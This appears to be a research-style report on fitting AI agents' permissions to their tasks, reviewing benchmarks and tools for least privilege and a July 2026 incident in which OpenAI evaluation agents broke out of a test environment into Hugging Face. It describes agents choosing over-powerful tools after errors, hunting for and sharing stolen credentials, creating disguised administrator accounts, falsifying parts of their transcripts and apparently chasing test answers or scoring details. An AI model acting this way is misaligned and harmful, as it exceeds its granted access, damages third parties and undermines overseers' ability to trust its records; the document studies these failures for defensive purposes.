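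Those weights don't account for how private the data is. Suppose customers attach bank details to their tickets, and the shop gives reading attachments a weight of 5. The two reading scopes then total 9, and manage-tickets again has the lower total, at 8. The result therefore depends on how serious the shop considers a leaked bank statement compared with a deleted ticket.

Some answers are wrong under any ranking, because the program adds up the scores of scopes without checking whether they overlap. Suppose that read-tickets and read-comments each cover one needed method and also let the agent read customers and orders. Each scores 3, one point per method. Manage-tickets covers all four of those methods and deletion, so it scores 5. The program selects manage-tickets over the pair, which scores 6 because customers and orders are counted twice. The pair authorises only four different methods,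 so selecting manage-tickets gives the agent an unneeded permission to delete.

Counting each authorised method only once fixes this. Let y(m) be 1 if any chosen scope authorises method m and 0 otherwise, and minimise Σ w(m) · y(m), where w(m) is the method's weight. If every weight is positive, a set that authorises strictly less always has a lower total, so the set with the lowest total must be minimal.

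### What MiniScope found in practice

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests written by a language model. They mainly compared it with asking a language model to choose the scopes. Commercial models from late 2025 matched MiniScope's answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and open models in 20% to 34%. The models had the most trouble with Google's applications, whose scopes form deep hierarchies. A model that chose a different minimal set with a higher cost was marked wrong, so the test partly measured agreement with MiniScope's costs.

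Models do much better when they only have to choose a permission set from a list. Xu offered six frontier models a mixture of minimal and larger sets for 285 Microsoft tasks, and they chose a minimal one 99.0% of the time. But in 22.1% of the decisions, another set on the list was at least as good as the chosen one on all four of Xu's measures and better on at least one. A model can therefore almost always choose a minimal set and still regularly take more power than it has to.

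MiniScope's calculations made requests take 1% to 6% longer. Asking a model to choose scopes for a request involving several applications used about 50,000 extra tokens and cost about six cents. MiniScope is the better tool for reading a permission table, though its overhead needs more thought.

The researchers also used MiniScope to check connectors, the links through which ChatGPT and Claude reach other services. They compared the number of methods each connector's permissions allowed with the smallest number that its advertised functions needed:

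| Service | ChatGPT: requested | ChatGPT: needed | Claude: requested | Claude: needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | not tested | not tested |

Six of the nine connectors requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar could only read data, but their permissions also allowed changing and deleting it. Claude's extra file permission was optional. OpenAI or Anthropic may have changed its connectors since December 2025.

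Zhu and colleagues list 32 methods for Notion in total, so a connector that can use all 32 can do everything a smaller set allows, and more. A higher count alone wouldn't prove that one set contains another, but here the larger set is the full list.

When MiniScope runs alongside an agent, it takes the list of needed methods from the agent's plan. If a malicious email causes the agent to plan a deletion, MiniScope will find the narrowest scope that permits deletion, and the user has to notice and refuse. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. People may not read so many prompts carefully. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts.

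### When to call a grant excessive

An investigator can list the methods that the user's original instruction required and look them up in the tables as they stood at the time. The comparison with the scopes the agent held then has these possible results:

- **The scopes don't cover the task.** The agent lacked something it needed, like the shop agent that couldn't delete a single return.
- **The scopes authorise strictly more than some sufficient set.** The grant was excessive. Whoever chose it could have given the agent less without affecting the task, and this holds however they rank the possible harms.
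- **The scopes form the only minimal set.** Nobody could have chosen a narrower grant from the published list.
- **The scopes form one of several minimal sets.** Whether the choice was a bad one depends on which harms matter most, so the investigator has to state a ranking.

For Maria's calendar assistant, the verdict is easy, because a scope for calendar events would have been enough to move her appointment.

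Suppose instead that an agent reads a BigQuery project's description with the `bigquery` scope and then deletes a table. The read-only scope would presumably have prevented the deletion, so by the test of causation the agent's extra permissions caused the harm. But the grant was minimal, and the read-only scope would have let the agent read data in 17 more services. If the company had chosen that scope and data had leaked from one of those services, the `bigquery` scope would have looked like the obvious choice. After an incident, the option that would have prevented it will nearly always look better, so the report should use a ranking that the company adopted beforehand. If the company had no ranking, the report can describe what each option would have allowed.

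Some tools calculate the smallest set of permissions from an application's past requests. Microsoft offers one that records requests while a developer uses an application and then lists the unnecessary permissions. *LeastPrivilegedMSGraph*, an open-source tool, compares an organisation's logs with the permissions its applications have. Both are useful for routine cleanup, but after an incident they would treat the harmful request as needed, as AWS's policy generator would.

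The tables also leave out which calendar, file or message a request concerns. Google has a scope for events on all of a user's calendars and another for events on calendars the user owns. MiniScope ranks the second as broader because it authorises a few more methods. If Maria's colleagues share their calendars with her, a program that counts methods would choose the first, which also lets the assistant change their appointments. Google's scopes for reading public events and for reading the user's own events authorise the same methods, so the program can't distinguish them. Xu acknowledges this limit and notes that adding such detail could only make more scopes incomparable.

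### When the narrowest scope is still too broad

Sometimes every scope on the list allows more than the task needs. An agent may have to send messages to only one Slack channel, but Zhu and colleagues note that the standard permission typically lets it message anyone in the workspace. The agent could then post a confidential document to the wrong channel, and its developer had no narrower permission to request. Railway's customers had much the same problem when they wanted a token only for managing domains.

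Sharma and colleagues tested how much scopes help in such cases. They took ordinary tasks and changed details of the agent's requests, such as the recipient of a payment, while keeping the type of request the same. A scope-based check allowed all the altered requests.

If no narrower scope exists, a developer can still ask the user to confirm each message or payment, or add a check that limits particular operations and values. Providers can remove more of the excess access by offering narrower permissions. For some Teams features, Microsoft already lets an authorised user give an application access to one team or chat instead of all of them.

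Providers could also remove many of the awkward choices between minimal sets by adding scopes. If two scopes both cover a task, a new scope limited to the methods they share would also cover it and be narrower than either. Xu estimates that 41% to 67% of incomparable pairs consist of a coarse scope and a finer one in overlapping areas, where a provider could naturally offer such a scope. The BigQuery pair is harder to replace because the new scope would have to limit both the services it reaches and what it can change, and Xu finds that few providers offer such scopes.

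## Experiments on fitting permissions to a task

In 2026, researchers tested whether an agent that has both a narrow tool and a broad one will pick the narrow one, and whether anyone can work out in advance what access it will need. Permission tables can show that a narrower choice existed, but they can't answer either question.

### How often agents reach for more power

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios, each with a user's request and six tools. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to change an employee's manager. Three of the tools do this through the ordinary personnel system, with its checks and notifications. The other three have far more power than the request needs. One writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to update every company directory at once. Any of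 the six can do the job alone, so the agent never needs a powerful one.

The agent has five turns. The first time it calls an ordinary tool, it gets a temporary error, such as a notice that the service is down for maintenance, but a second call to the same tool works. The powerful tools work on the first call. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

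Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst were two small open models, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and Llama-3.1-8B (55.9%). GPT-5.2 did it in 9.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2.6%. All 11 models predate June 2026, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

Yang and colleagues also graded 3,600 real tools on a five-level scale of privilege, from reading public data to destructive or security-critical actions. They used the grades only to choose the benchmark's subject areas, keeping those with many tools at level three or above. The benchmark's own tools are new, and each is simply labelled as ordinary or powerful.

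The benchmark excludes ambiguous cases. A tool stayed in only if two language models both judged that it could complete the task alone. Two people then checked the remaining scenarios, and a third settled disagreements. They dropped a scenario if an ordinary tool fell short, if only a powerful tool would work, or if it was unclear which tools had more privilege. The agents therefore can't be excused for lacking a good alternative. But in real work an agent often can't tell in advance whether a narrow tool will be enough, and choosing a broader one may be reasonable. Because the benchmark leaves those cases out, the 30% figure doesn't measure how often an agent will overreach on a company's own tasks.

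The temporary errors affect the figure even more. GPT-5.2 overreached in 53 scenarios, but it chose a powerful tool at the start in only five of them. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark on eight models and switched the errors off for three of them. Two Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios without errors, and overreached in 56.6% and 63.4% with them. ToolPrivBench therefore mostly measures what agents do when something goes wrong. That is worth measuring, since the agents at PocketOS and the furniture shop both did their damage after a setback. But the benchmark's errors are all outages, so it can't show what an agent does when a server refuses a request for lack of permission.

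The rerun also exposed a weakness in the scoring. An agent passes if it tries each ordinary tool once and then uses the master credentials, even though a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. Kimi K2.5 overreached in 18.0% of scenarios by the official count, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. Llama-3.1-8B overreached in 12.9%, compared with the 55.9% that Yang and colleagues had measured. After its first error, it often called a tool that didn't exist, which ended the run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 again had the lowest overreach rate, but it finished only 19.9% of the scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the problem, which is annoying for the user but is what Crane would have wanted from the agent at PocketOS.

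Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably improve its choice of tools. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models, and both became much more likely to refuse. The share of scenarios in which the model overreached fell from 68.8% to 62.5% for one model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for the other. Training on least privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

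### Predicting permissions from the task description

If an agent can't be relied on to leave a powerful tool alone, the obvious remedy is to withhold it. Noyan tested software that reads the task description and decides which permissions to issue before the agent starts. This software produced the large reduction in excess permissions that Noyan reported for task-level limits.

The software is a classifier that gives each of 15 permissions a confidence score between 0 and 1. Riskier permissions need higher scores, and in the main setting the threshold is 0.7 for high-risk permissions, 0.5 for medium-risk ones and 0.3 for low-risk ones. Suppose the task is "email the October invoice to our supplier", and that sending external email and reading the database are both high-risk permissions. If the classifier gives 0.8 to sending email and 0.6 to reading the database, the agent can send email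 but can't read the database, so the task fails if the invoice is stored there.

Noyan used 600 invented office tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needed. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100. It denied at least one needed permission in 21% of the test tasks and granted at least one unneeded permission in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model given only six examples, denied needed permissions less often (11% of tasks) but granted unneeded ones more often (42%). With only 100 test tasks, the true rate behind the 21% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

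Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for use in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be denied a needed permission, and at least 90% of grants had to be correct, averaged across the permissions. No setting met both conditions. With a threshold of 0.8 for every permission, RoBERTa-large got 94% of its grants right but denied a needed permission in 27% of tasks. Claude Haiku's loosest setting reduced that to 10%, but only 70% of its grants were correct.

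Noyan blames the remaining errors mainly on permissions that are too broad. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the risk from wrongly granted permissions, and it covers both a public price list and customers' bank details. A better classifier can't separate the two if the company has only one permission for both.

Noyan also added rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading an uploaded file and making web requests. The rules made no difference when the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without the classifier, each agent received every permission its department might need, and the rules blocked 28 of the data department's 90 tasks. None of the 28 needed both permissions in the forbidden pair, but the department's list contained both, so the rule removed one of them. Noyan suggests applying such rules only when an agent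 tries to use the second permission.

The classifier also relies on the task description being genuine, so if an attacker changes the description, it will issue whatever permissions the altered task needs. The test tasks were probably clearer than most real requests, because experts who independently labelled them agreed almost perfectly with the original labels.

### Authorising one payment

Even a perfect classifier would have to choose from the permissions that a bank offers, and the "make transfers" permission covers any amount to anyone. Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, a system in which the bank works out the expected payment from the user's request and accepts only that payment.

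Suppose a user asks an agent to "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". PAuth handles the request like this:

1. The user checks the task and submits it, and both banks receive it.
2. A language model at Chase translates the task into the request it expects, which is a transfer to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi answers $400 and signs the answer, along with a record of where the number came from.
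4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $100 to Citi and attaches the signed answer.
5. Chase checks the signature, works out that 400 / 4 = 100, and makes the transfer.

If the agent asks for $101, or for $100 to someone else, the request doesn't match and Chase asks the user to approve it. The agent can't claim a larger balance, because it can't forge Citi's signature. This is stricter than a spending limit, since an agent told to pay $100 under a $500 limit could pay $499. The authorisation also ends with the task, so it leaves no standing permission for the owner to revoke after an incident.

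Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 ordinary tasks in banking, shopping, travel and office work, and on 634 requests they altered by changing a value, swapping a tool or skipping a condition. PAuth accepted every ordinary task and blocked every altered request. Of the 100 tasks, 26 took at least five requests, and to get the same protection from ordinary prompts, a user would have had to check the values in each one. A perfect score on 100 tasks does not rule out a true failure rate of about 3%, even on similar tasks.

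The results also depend on two assumptions, that the task is unambiguous and that the server's language model translates it correctly. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which is fair when the task is to pay somebody but less convincing for the incidents in which people most disagree about what the task needed. If PocketOS's agent had been told to "get staging working again", Railway could not have derived a list of expected requests. The deletion would not have matched any expected request, so Railway would have asked Crane to approve it. That might well have saved the database, but Railway would also have had to ask him about most of the agent's other requests.

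PAuth also needs every service involved to adopt it and run a language model that reads users' tasks, so an investigator is unlikely to find it in use soon.

### Showing the agent what each permission costs

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* assumes that an agent's needs will change as it works. The agent begins with a few permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit that its owner sets. Each loan expires after a fixed time and has a price per minute, which comes out of a budget that slowly refills. The agent sees the prices before it chooses an action, and can return a permission early to use less of its budget. Some combinations are forbidden at any price, such as having access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out all at once.

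In the paper's example, an agent fixes a failing build in a public code repository. Read access has a weight of 1 and write access a weight of 3. The price per minute is the total weight of the access the agent has borrowed, times a multiplier that grows as the agent approaches the forbidden combination. The agent has already read comments from strangers, so the multiplier starts at 1.5, and the price of read access is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access would let the agent publish things, which raises the multiplier to 3, so the price of holding both is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

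The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, which uses 9 units. It then borrows write access for another six minutes. The rate rises slightly with repeated requests and is now about 14 units a minute, so this step uses 84 units and brings the total to 93. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units and given the agent write access for more than three times as long.

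These figures come from an illustrative simulation in which the agent was assumed to care about the price. Parkinson and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the proposal, then tested whether real models do. They labelled every tool in ToolPrivBench with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10, and compared this with a plain instruction to follow least privilege and retry failed tools first. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, show the general pattern:

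| What the model saw | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Cost labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels mostly made the model try the ordinary tools first and then use a powerful one anyway. They halved early overreach (first column), while labels giving each tool's response time did not reduce it. But with DeepSeek-v3.2, the share of scenarios in which the model used a powerful tool at any point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. The instruction helped more, probably because it specified what to do after an error. Even with both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios, none of which required one.

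The experiment tested only the labels, and nobody has yet published a test of the budget, the loans or the forbidden combinations with a working agent. Those parts are meant to restrict the agent even if it ignores the prices, provided that every credential comes from the service that issues the loans. The token that PocketOS's agent found didn't come from such a service, so the budget wouldn't have counted it.

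### Replaying a task with an action removed

*SkillScope* checks the skills that people install to extend an agent, but its method could also help an investigator. One of the skills it examined, "deep-work", is supposed to track a user's working sessions and draw a chart. The skill also tells the agent to send its report to someone on Telegram and to collect the computer's network settings and command history.

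To find actions like these, *SkillScope* first maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code and picks out those that don't fit the skill's stated purpose. A language model writes realistic requests that should trigger each suspect action. The system runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the suspect action removed. A language model flags the action if the request didn't authorise it or if the second run still completed the task.

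In a test on 200 skills that people had labelled by hand, the system found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. A language model that judged the actions without running them found 82 and wrongly flagged 25, so the replays made detection more accurate. Of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, the system flagged 6,590, or nearly 10%. A manual check of a sample suggested that about 94% of those flags were correct.

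It was less accurate at judging single actions in particular tasks, which is what an investigator needs to do. It missed 35 of 507 over-privileged actions and wrongly flagged 33 of 230 legitimate ones. The test of necessity can also be too strict. A skill that copies a file before editing it might fail the test because the edit works without the copy, though most users would be glad to have the copy.

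### How well people set permissions

Many agents leave decisions about data access to the user. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with various tools. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

No participant got every decision right, and only 18.7% made the appropriate choice for at least 90% of the data. At least once, 97% shared something unnecessary and 91% withheld something necessary, but participants shared too much much more often than too little. When they mistakenly thought the assistant needed data, they shared it about 78% of the time. Even when they correctly judged data to be unnecessary, they shared it in more than a third of cases. They were more careful with sensitive data, and withheld their social security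 number in 46.3% of the cases where the task required it.

Wu and colleagues then trained a model to make these decisions for users, and it matched the users' choices 85.1% of the time. Such a model could save people many interruptions, but because it predicts what a user would allow, its decisions are a poor guide for an investigator trying to establish what the task needed.

The participants were at least thinking about each choice. Users of a coding agent face permission prompts all day, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they approve 93% of them. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither figure proves that people are careless, because most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval.

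An experiment in the August article is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and during each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

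People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. Part of the gap may exist because plans deserve rejection more often. The gap still gives some support to designs that request approval for the whole task, as PAuth does, instead of for each step.

### Can anyone know the needs in advance?

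The main objection to fitting permissions to a task is that nobody knows what an open-ended task needs until the work is under way. Wu and colleagues make this point about data, and anyone who has tried to fix a broken program will recognise it. The measured error rates show how far it holds:

| Method | Wrongly refused | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, before the task | 21% of tasks | 23% of tasks |
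| Claude Haiku 4.5, before the task | 11% of tasks | 42% of tasks |
| PAuth, at each request | 0 of 100 tasks | 0 of 634 altered requests |
| Anthropic's automatic check, at each action | 0.4% of 10,000 actions | 17% of 52 actions |

The last row comes from Anthropic's earlier article. The 52 cases are real ones in which an agent tried something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised.

Deciding during the work looks far more accurate partly because its wrong refusals are counted per action, while RoBERTa-large's errors are counted per task. If an agent takes 50 actions and the check wrongly refuses 0.4% of them, independently of each other, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is 1 − 0.996^50, or about 18%. That is close to the 21% of tasks that lost a needed permission under RoBERTa-large. A wrong refusal during the work does less harm, however, because the agent gets the refusal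 immediately and can usually find another way.

The objection is largely right about exact predictions. Even for short, clearly worded office tasks, the software got the permissions wrong in a substantial share of cases, and open-ended tasks would presumably be harder. PAuth's perfect score doesn't answer the objection, because the user's wishes were stated exactly in its test tasks.

But an owner can rule out the worst outcomes without predicting exactly which permissions a task will need. Anyone could have said that PocketOS's agent didn't need to delete the production database to repair the staging environment, even though a complete list of the permissions it did need was impossible to write in advance. An owner can set a limit that comfortably covers the needed permissions and let the agent request more within that limit, as the elastic proposal does.

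Wrong refusals also cause problems. If a company runs 1,000 tasks a day and 21% of them lack a permission, someone has to handle 210 requests for more access and, judging by the evidence on approvals, will probably soon be clicking "yes" without reading. Noyan's argument that a wrong refusal at least gives an attacker nothing to use holds only if the agent has no other credential within reach. In one incident in Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and started searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did.

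Deciding permissions only when the agent acts still leaves room for disagreement about how broadly to read a task. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automatic check detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

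### Estimating the needed permissions after an incident

An investigator has an easier job than the software because the task is over and the logs record what the agent did. Some of these methods, though designed for other purposes, could help estimate the needed permissions (N).

Replaying the task is the most useful experiment. The investigator gives the agent the original instruction in an isolated copy of the system, blocks the harmful action, and sees whether the agent can still do the job. If Maria's assistant can move her appointment without access to her mail, the task didn't need her mail. Agents don't behave identically each time, so one replay isn't enough. One success shows the job is possible without the action, but one failure may be due to chance.

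In the furniture shop case, if the investigator only blocked the agent from deleting database tables, the agent would fail to remove the duplicate return because it couldn't delete a single return. That failure could be mistaken for evidence that the task required deleting the table. The investigator therefore has to add permission to delete a single return to the copy first. If the agent then removes the duplicate and leaves the table alone, the task didn't require deleting the table.

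A classifier like Noyan's can give a second opinion. Its only input is the task description, so it can't be biased by knowledge of the damage, as a person might be. A company would have to train it on its own tasks and permissions. With error rates like those above, the classifier's answer shouldn't settle a disputed case.

For a precise instruction, the investigator can follow PAuth's translation step and list the requests the task implies, including amounts and recipients, then compare the list with the log. This gives the narrowest estimate of N and would catch a payment of the right kind to the wrong person. It won't work for an instruction as vague as "fix staging". If the investigator can list the needed requests, a program such as MiniScope can turn the list into a set of scopes.

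Investigators can also easily copy the check that Yang and colleagues used to build their benchmark. For each powerful tool the agent used, the investigator tests whether a weaker tool the agent also had would have been enough. If so, the agent didn't need the powerful one, even if it had run into errors.

Approval records are evidence of what the user allowed, so they belong with the granted permissions (G). A user who clicked "yes" to a deletion after 50 other prompts may have authorised it, but the click is almost no evidence of whether the task needed the deletion.

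## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: tracing actions taken with shared and found credentials

Knowing what a task needed helps an investigator only if they also know which agent did the work and who was running it. In July 2026, AI models in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, but neither company had evidence until 20 July that the intruders were OpenAI's agents.

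The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report attributes most of the intrusion to agents running an internal research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

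### One credential for many agents

OpenAI's test environment was meant to keep agents off the internet. The agents installed software through Artifactory, an internal service that holds copies of public packages. By design, many workloads (separate training or evaluation runs) shared a credential for this service. That is reasonable for downloading public software, since it hardly matters which agent fetched which package. But if an agent uses the credential for something else, the name attached to it doesn't identify which of those workloads was responsible.

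OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the package service, but this didn't give each agent its own identity. On 9 July, agents obtained tokens for the rebuilt service that were valid for a year and belonged to no named user. The service's user list could also mislead investigators, because agents had created two administrator accounts in June. An investigator in a hurry could mistake one of them, "karchive7dee-admin", for an engineer's account.

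Many agents could have been responsible. OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine its records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that tens of thousands of agents started work on ExploitGym from 8 July. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 of them from one another, but they were in contact through the package service, which did not keep its users apart. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

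A separate credential for each agent would have helped only partly, because these agents passed credentials to one another. For each credential, the log would have named the agent OpenAI issued it to, which might not be the agent that used it.

### Requests in other people's names

Hugging Face had the opposite problem. Its records contained plenty of names, but they were the wrong ones.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and shared the credentials with other agents. Unlike the token the PocketOS agent found, which belonged to the company it was working for, these credentials belonged to strangers. When a GPT-5.6 agent used exposed user credentials to create a repository, the action would have looked like ordinary user activity to Hugging Face. Once inside Hugging Face's systems, the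 agents used credentials belonging to the company's own services, so some of their requests would have appeared to come from its own machines.

Other clues would also have led an investigator to third parties who were themselves victims. The agents worked from a sandbox (an isolated space for running code) that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. They used a credential that had already leaked onto the public internet to store files in a user's account at a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four services that its models had accessed with exposed credentials during the incident.

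On 26 May, agents in a separate OpenAI research workload had used six exposed Hugging Face tokens. OpenAI has no evidence that connects this to the intrusion. A search of Hugging Face's logs for suspicious use of such tokens could have mixed both sets of actions, so misused tokens were not a reliable sign of this intrusion.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, could therefore describe what the intruder had done but not identify it. The company had determined that an autonomous agent system was responsible, apparently one built on software for security research. It wrote that the model was "still not known", and suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model without any. The guess about security research was close, but both suggestions about the model were wrong. A developer was running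 its own models with some safeguards deliberately switched off.

### What 17,000 events could establish

Hugging Face had unusually good evidence of the intruder's actions. According to its disclosure, it ran AI analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

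A later account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), raises the count to about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The count draws on some of the agents' own logs, according to Hugging Face's explanation, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face retrieved these logs from the Modal customer's sandbox while stopping the intrusion, then matched the commands in them with records from its own platform.

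The investigator at the furniture shop used the same method to match an agent's run log with CloudTrail. But the shop's run log began with a ticket from Leila, while the sandbox logs evidently did not show who had launched the agents. Hugging Face could link thousands of actions to one campaign without being able to tell which company was behind it.

### The match on 20 July

OpenAI read the disclosure and, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether its own data was affected. Nobody at either company had yet connected OpenAI's agents to the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI.

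At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests associated with the package service's roles. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. At that point, they had no sign of a connection to Hugging Face. The activity behind the alert was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion, and at least some of it came from a different internal model. OpenAI discovered its agents' intrusion while investigating the alert.

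The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the Organization 1 account and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Three things then matched:

- **Credentials.** Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, because its own investigation had shown that an intruder took them.
- **A hostname.** The network name of OpenAI's package service had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
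- **A third-party account.** So had the same Organization 1 account.

Two intruders can steal the same secret, so the matching credentials do not establish that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's report concludes from them only that this was possible. The matching account is also inconclusive, since anyone who found the leaked credential could have used the account. These two matches are not fully independent, because OpenAI found the credentials in that account's files. The hostname is better evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use the name of OpenAI's internal service. An attacker could have planted it to mislead investigators, but that would not explain why OpenAI's records showed its agents using the same account.

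Until that conversation, each company had only part of the picture:

| Date | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Nothing | An ExploitGym run was behind suspicious activity on its research network; staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Nothing | Someone had gained administrator rights over the package service |
| 16 July | AI agents had broken in, run by an unknown party | By the next day, that Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion |
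| 19 July | No change | ExploitGym agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | The credentials, hostname and account matched OpenAI's evidence | Its agents were probably the intruders |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly named its models | The same |

The entry for 27 June suggests that the shared credential explains only part of the delay. OpenAI had traced misbehaviour to the right evaluation two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, and it acknowledges in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The credential made it hard to tell which agent was acting, but responders could have stopped the whole evaluation without knowing that.

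### From the company to the agent

The match identified OpenAI but not the particular agents. To identify those, investigators had the transcripts of individual runs, which contain each agent's reasoning and actions.

The agent that steals a credential may not be the one that uses it. One GPT-5.6 agent read ten protected rows of a dataset with a production credential that other agents had given it. Hugging Face's log would presumably have recorded its own dataset service reading the rows. Even an investigator who then found the agent that took the credential would have blamed the wrong agent for reading them.

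The transcripts are imperfect evidence too. Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 of them and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7%, always on a small scale. According to OpenAI's report, none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two reports may describe different records. Either way, it is safer to check a transcript against a log the agent could not write to. Hugging Face's logs are useful for this, although agents with administrator rights there might have been able to alter some of them.

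### A task that needed nothing from Hugging Face

To do an ExploitGym task as intended, an agent had to attack a target program inside the test environment, and it might have to install some packages. OpenAI's first statement describes network access as limited to installing packages. For Hugging Face's systems, the set of needed permissions (N) was therefore empty, and the usual formulas give:

- excess = G \ ∅ = G
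- overreach = U \ ∅ = U

All of the agents' access at Hugging Face was excess and all of their actions there were overreach, but classifying them this way is not much use. A credential that reads the status of one machine counts as entirely excess, and so does one that controls a whole group of machines. Hugging Face also can't fix anything by comparing its permissions with what ExploitGym needed, because it never granted any permissions for ExploitGym.

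N was empty even if some of the tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and those 198 include 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. No set of permissions is sufficient for an impossible task. An agent that took its task to be "get a passing score" might have needed the solutions, which OpenAI and Hugging Face think the agents were after, or the details of how the scoring worked, which Wijk and colleagues think was the main aim. But OpenAI was measuring whether a model could exploit the weakness itself, and stealing the answer defeats that purpose.

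A better baseline is the job the owner issued each credential for. If P(c) is the set of actions credential c permits and J(c) is the set that job requires, the credential's excess permissions are P(c) \ J(c). By this measure, the PocketOS token was too broad for managing domains, regardless of the agent's task in staging.

By that standard, the 14 user tokens may have had no excess permissions, since people who publish datasets need write access to the platform. The fault was that the tokens were publicly exposed. The case is different for Hugging Face's own service credentials, two of which make a useful comparison.

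### A node credential and a connector credential

Hugging Face runs its production software on Kubernetes, a system that spreads programs over many machines. A *cluster* is a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together. Each machine is a *node*, and the programs on it run in units called *pods*.

A GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for one worker's node. With them it could read information about that node and its pod. It also tried to list other resources in the cluster and read the cluster's stored secrets, but Hugging Face's servers denied those requests.

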